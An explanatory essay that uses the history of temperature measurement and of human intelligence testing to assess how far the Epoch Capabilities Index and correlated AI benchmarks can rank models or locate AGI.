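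The chemist Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. In an 1842 experiment, water boiled at over 105°C while its steam stayed within a few tenths of a degree of 100°C. But in the 1880s John Aitken found that without dust, steam could cool below its usual temperature without condensing. The fixed point had held partly by luck, because ordinary air is dusty and nobody had filtered it.

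### Which thermometer to believe

Suppose a maker marks 0 and 100 on three thermometers, one filled with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water, and divides the space between the marks on each into 100 equal degrees. The three agree at 0 and 100 but not in between, as figures from NYU's slides show.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
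| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of them can be right, and it is hard to find out which. We can't see temperature, so we infer it from something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. That requires a law connecting height to temperature. To test the law, we would have to compare heights with the true temperatures, which we can't know without a thermometer we already trust. Chang calls this circle the *problem of nomic measurement* ("nomic" means "concerning laws").

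An operationalist could resolve the disagreement between thermometers by declaring that each liquid defines its own temperature. De Luc wanted to know which liquid was right, so he mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and assumed that the mixture's temperature was exactly halfway between the two. On his scale, water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so halfway was 40. Mercury read 38.6, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2, and he concluded that nature had provided mercury for making thermometers. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. The chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, and nobody could test it without a trustworthy thermometer.

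In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tried a more modest test. A type of thermometer can't be trusted if thermometers of that type disagree with each other, so he varied their construction and compared the readings. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Regnault chose air because two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

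His test relied only on the principle that an object can't have two temperatures at once, not on any theory of heat. But two air thermometers could agree because they shared the same error, and when Regnault used a different gas, its readings drifted almost three degrees from those of air. He was also fortunate to get a clear result. If mercury and alcohol thermometers had each agreed with others of their type but not with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them.

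### A scale without a substance

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. His definition of 1854 uses an imaginary, perfectly efficient heat engine, which takes heat from a hot body, turns some of it into work and passes the rest to a colder body. The two temperatures stand in the same ratio as the two amounts of heat:

T₁ / T₂ = Q₁ / Q₂

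If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and passes on 300, the hot body's temperature is four thirds of the cold one's. If the cold body is melting ice, at about 273 degrees above absolute zero, the hot body is at about 364 degrees, or 91°C.

Nobody can build such an engine. But Thomson showed that an ideal-gas thermometer would give the same temperatures, so he needed to know how much real gases differed from an ideal one. He and James Joule forced gases through a narrow opening. An ideal gas would stay at the same temperature, but a real gas usually cools slightly, and they used the change to calculate a correction. By their figures, as given in NYU's slides, the air thermometer differed from the absolute scale by less than half a degree up to 300°C, so Regnault had chosen an excellent instrument, though he had no way to prove it.

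The correction also looks circular, because calculating it requires absolute temperatures, and only the uncorrected thermometer was available to measure them. Later physicists explicitly treated the air thermometer's reading as if it were the absolute temperature, calculated a correction, adjusted the thermometer and could then repeat the calculation. This works only if the corrections keep shrinking, which is not guaranteed.

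Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. Investigators begin with a standard they know may be faulty and use it to build a better one, which can then expose faults in the first. NYU's slides give an example from Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel's starting temperature affected the result unless it matched the mixture's final temperature, which he was trying to find. Chang suggests guessing a starting temperature for the vessel, measuring the mixture, warming or cooling the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment. Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 30°C and the vessel's starting temperature has a weight of one tenth in the result. A vessel at 50°C gives a reading of 32°C, one at 32°C gives 30.2°C, and the next reading is 30.02°C.

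The concept of temperature changed along with the instruments. People trusted the earliest instruments because they mostly agreed with touch. But after one hand has been in hot water and the other in cold, lukewarm water feels cool to the first and warm to the second. An instrument gives a single reading for the same water, and people came to trust that reading over touch. By 1854 the definition of temperature no longer referred to touch at all.

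*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that AI tests often rely on ad hoc measures without a coherent theory. Thermometry also lacked one for more than two centuries, so the lack of a theory is by itself a poor reason to dismiss a benchmark. But thermometry had fixed points and instruments that agreed with one another, and eventually a theory explained why they agreed.

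### Intelligence tests after a century

Tests of human intelligence have made some of the progress that thermometers did. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests all correlated positively. He explained this by a general intelligence, *g*, that contributes to every score. *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”* (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022) says that this basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century. In 1923 Edwin Boring remarked that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, much as Chang's investigators started from whatever thermometer they had, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession.

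The tests do well by Regnault's standard. Krakauer cites a finding that estimates of g from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95. The scores also help predict school results and job performance. But psychologists still have no theory like Kelvin's. According to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a century of research has produced no consensus on where g comes from.

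They also disagree about whether g is a cause or a summary. Temperature is a cause, since a rise in temperature makes mercury expand. A consumer price index is a summary, since it rises when bread prices rise but doesn't raise them. Spearman thought g was a cause, like temperature. One rival view is that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another, called *mutualism*, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child who knows more words understands more explanations and so gets better at reasoning, which makes it easier to work out what new words mean. The scores would then correlate even if there were no general ability behind them.

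We can't decide between these views from the correlations alone. *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy* reports that critics point out that any set of scores with only positive correlations will fit a model with a general factor, whether or not one exists. Following people over time gives better evidence. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about 18 months apart. Those who began with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning, and those who began as better reasoners gained more vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. The study covers only two abilities, and a general factor could also exist.

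Schools and employers can use a score without knowing whether g causes test performance or only summarizes it, but the answer affects what they can infer from the score. If g is a cause, a high score is a reason to expect ability at untested tasks. If g is a summary, they need a further reason to expect that, just as a price index gives little information about goods left out of the basket.

### Forty-one benchmarks on one scale

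The Epoch Capabilities Index is probably the closest thing AI has to a thermometer. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale that remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help show how hard A and C are relative to each other. Physicists extended the temperature scale in a similar way, using instruments with overlapping ranges.

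Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how quickly scores rise as capability increases. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of all three that together best fit the published scores. Epoch rescales benchmarks on which a model could score points by guessing. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information.

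The next table shows two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML is a test of machine-learning programming.

| Model's index value | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI separates these three models better. But at an index value of 170, the formula gives about 99% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML, so only WeirdML would still have room to show much improvement.

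The formula doesn't fix the numbers on the scale, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors serve the same purpose as the freezing and boiling points of water. As with the three thermometers, agreeing on the anchors does not determine the values between or beyond them. Someone could replace every index value C with 2^(C/10), so that the value doubled with every ten points on Epoch's scale. With a matching change, the formula would predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Epoch's scale makes the steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 equal, but on the new scale the second step would be twice as large as the first. METR's time horizon already uses a formula of this second kind, with hours as its unit.

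The scores are therefore better evidence for the order of the models than for the distances between them. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y…*, a forum post, makes the same point about IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Epoch AI concedes that an index value "on its own, is an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores. Physicists had the same problem with the mercury scale until Thomson's definition gave them a reason to call two intervals equal, and no theory of AI capability yet provides such a reason.

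### Whether one number is enough

A single scale makes sense only if models' scores mostly rise and fall together. Several analyses have found that they do. The table shows how much of the variation in scores one dimension accounts for. It includes an earlier result by Ilić and Gignac that Krakauer cites. The second row comes from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and the third from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

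| Analysis | Data | Share on one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90%, or 77% after adjusting for release date |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least eight scores | About half |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the methods differ and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores. The percentages also depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which raises the correlations, just as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Krakauer's adjustment for release date removes part of this effect.

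Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size, meaning the number of adjustable values they contain. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in the scores appeared to be a stand-in for size. A statistical model that treated size separately fitted the scores better and no longer produced this factor. Size may well be a common cause of high scores, but, like a child's age, it is not an ability.

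Some of the variation left after researchers remove the main dimension is systematic. Krakauer found that models which did unusually well for their overall level on competition mathematics also tended to do unusually well on hard science questions, and unusually badly on school arithmetic problems and short programming tasks. Epoch found a weaker second dimension on which models scored high if they were good at using software and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this dimension were all versions of Claude, so Epoch called it "Claudiness".

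The *ADELE technical blog* points out that earlier studies disagreed even about the number of factors; one found three and another found only one. It argues that such an analysis needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities, which psychologists took decades to assemble for people. A battery made up mainly of exam questions could produce a single strong factor because it lacks the tests that would reveal a second.

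Still, AI benchmarks may pass a version of Regnault's test. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. If every pair of benchmarks correlated that strongly, two indices, each built from its own ten benchmarks, would correlate at about 0.96, roughly as well as different sets of human intelligence tests do. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cautions that comparing models released years apart also raises these correlations. Agreement could be much weaker among the leading models of a single month, which people most want to rank.

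### Where AGI would begin

If the index became as dependable as Regnault's air thermometer, researchers could say with confidence that one model was more capable than another, or that progress had sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, already uses its scale to make forecasts and look for accelerations. But researchers would still need another way to decide where on the scale AGI begins. Similarly, a thermometer can show that a patient's temperature is 38°C, but doctors had to study patients to decide that this counts as a fever.

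A line on the index could be justified in a similar way if something important changed at that value, for example if only systems scoring above 180 could hold down most office jobs. People would still have to agree that holding down office jobs is what they mean by AGI. The index doesn't indicate where such a change might occur, because its formula assumes that scores rise smoothly.

The definitions also compare machines with people, who are hard to place on a scale built from differences between models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to add several levels of human performance, but calls putting people and AI systems on one axis "quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. A person might score 95% on a set of unfamiliar games and 30% on graduate science questions, while a model scores 5% and 90%. A single number for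 the person would mostly reflect how many benchmarks of each kind the index contained. The paper therefore uses four axes, on which "human-level" would be a region whose boundary someone has to draw.

Epoch's anchors are also weaker than the steam point. Any laboratory with a kettle and a barometer can reproduce steam at normal pressure. The companies that own GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet can withdraw them, and outsiders then couldn't run new benchmarks on them. Epoch chose the two models to set the units, and neither marks human level or any other agreed stage.

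A more serious difference is that developers train models to do well on the kinds of benchmark that feed the index. The temperature of Regnault's oil bath did not depend on which thermometer he preferred, so agreement among his air thermometers was evidence about the thermometers. Agreement among AI benchmarks has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, one underlying ability governs performance on all of them. In the contingent case, customers want models that can do many things, and developers work separately on each. The scores would look much the same in both cases, but only the deep case would make a higher index value a good reason to expect improvement on tasks nobody had trained for. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming and its models were not exceptional at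 advanced mathematics.

Epoch suggests testing this with a benchmark of an unusual task that models have not been trained on, to see whether its scores still follow the general trend. But only the developers know what their models have been trained on.
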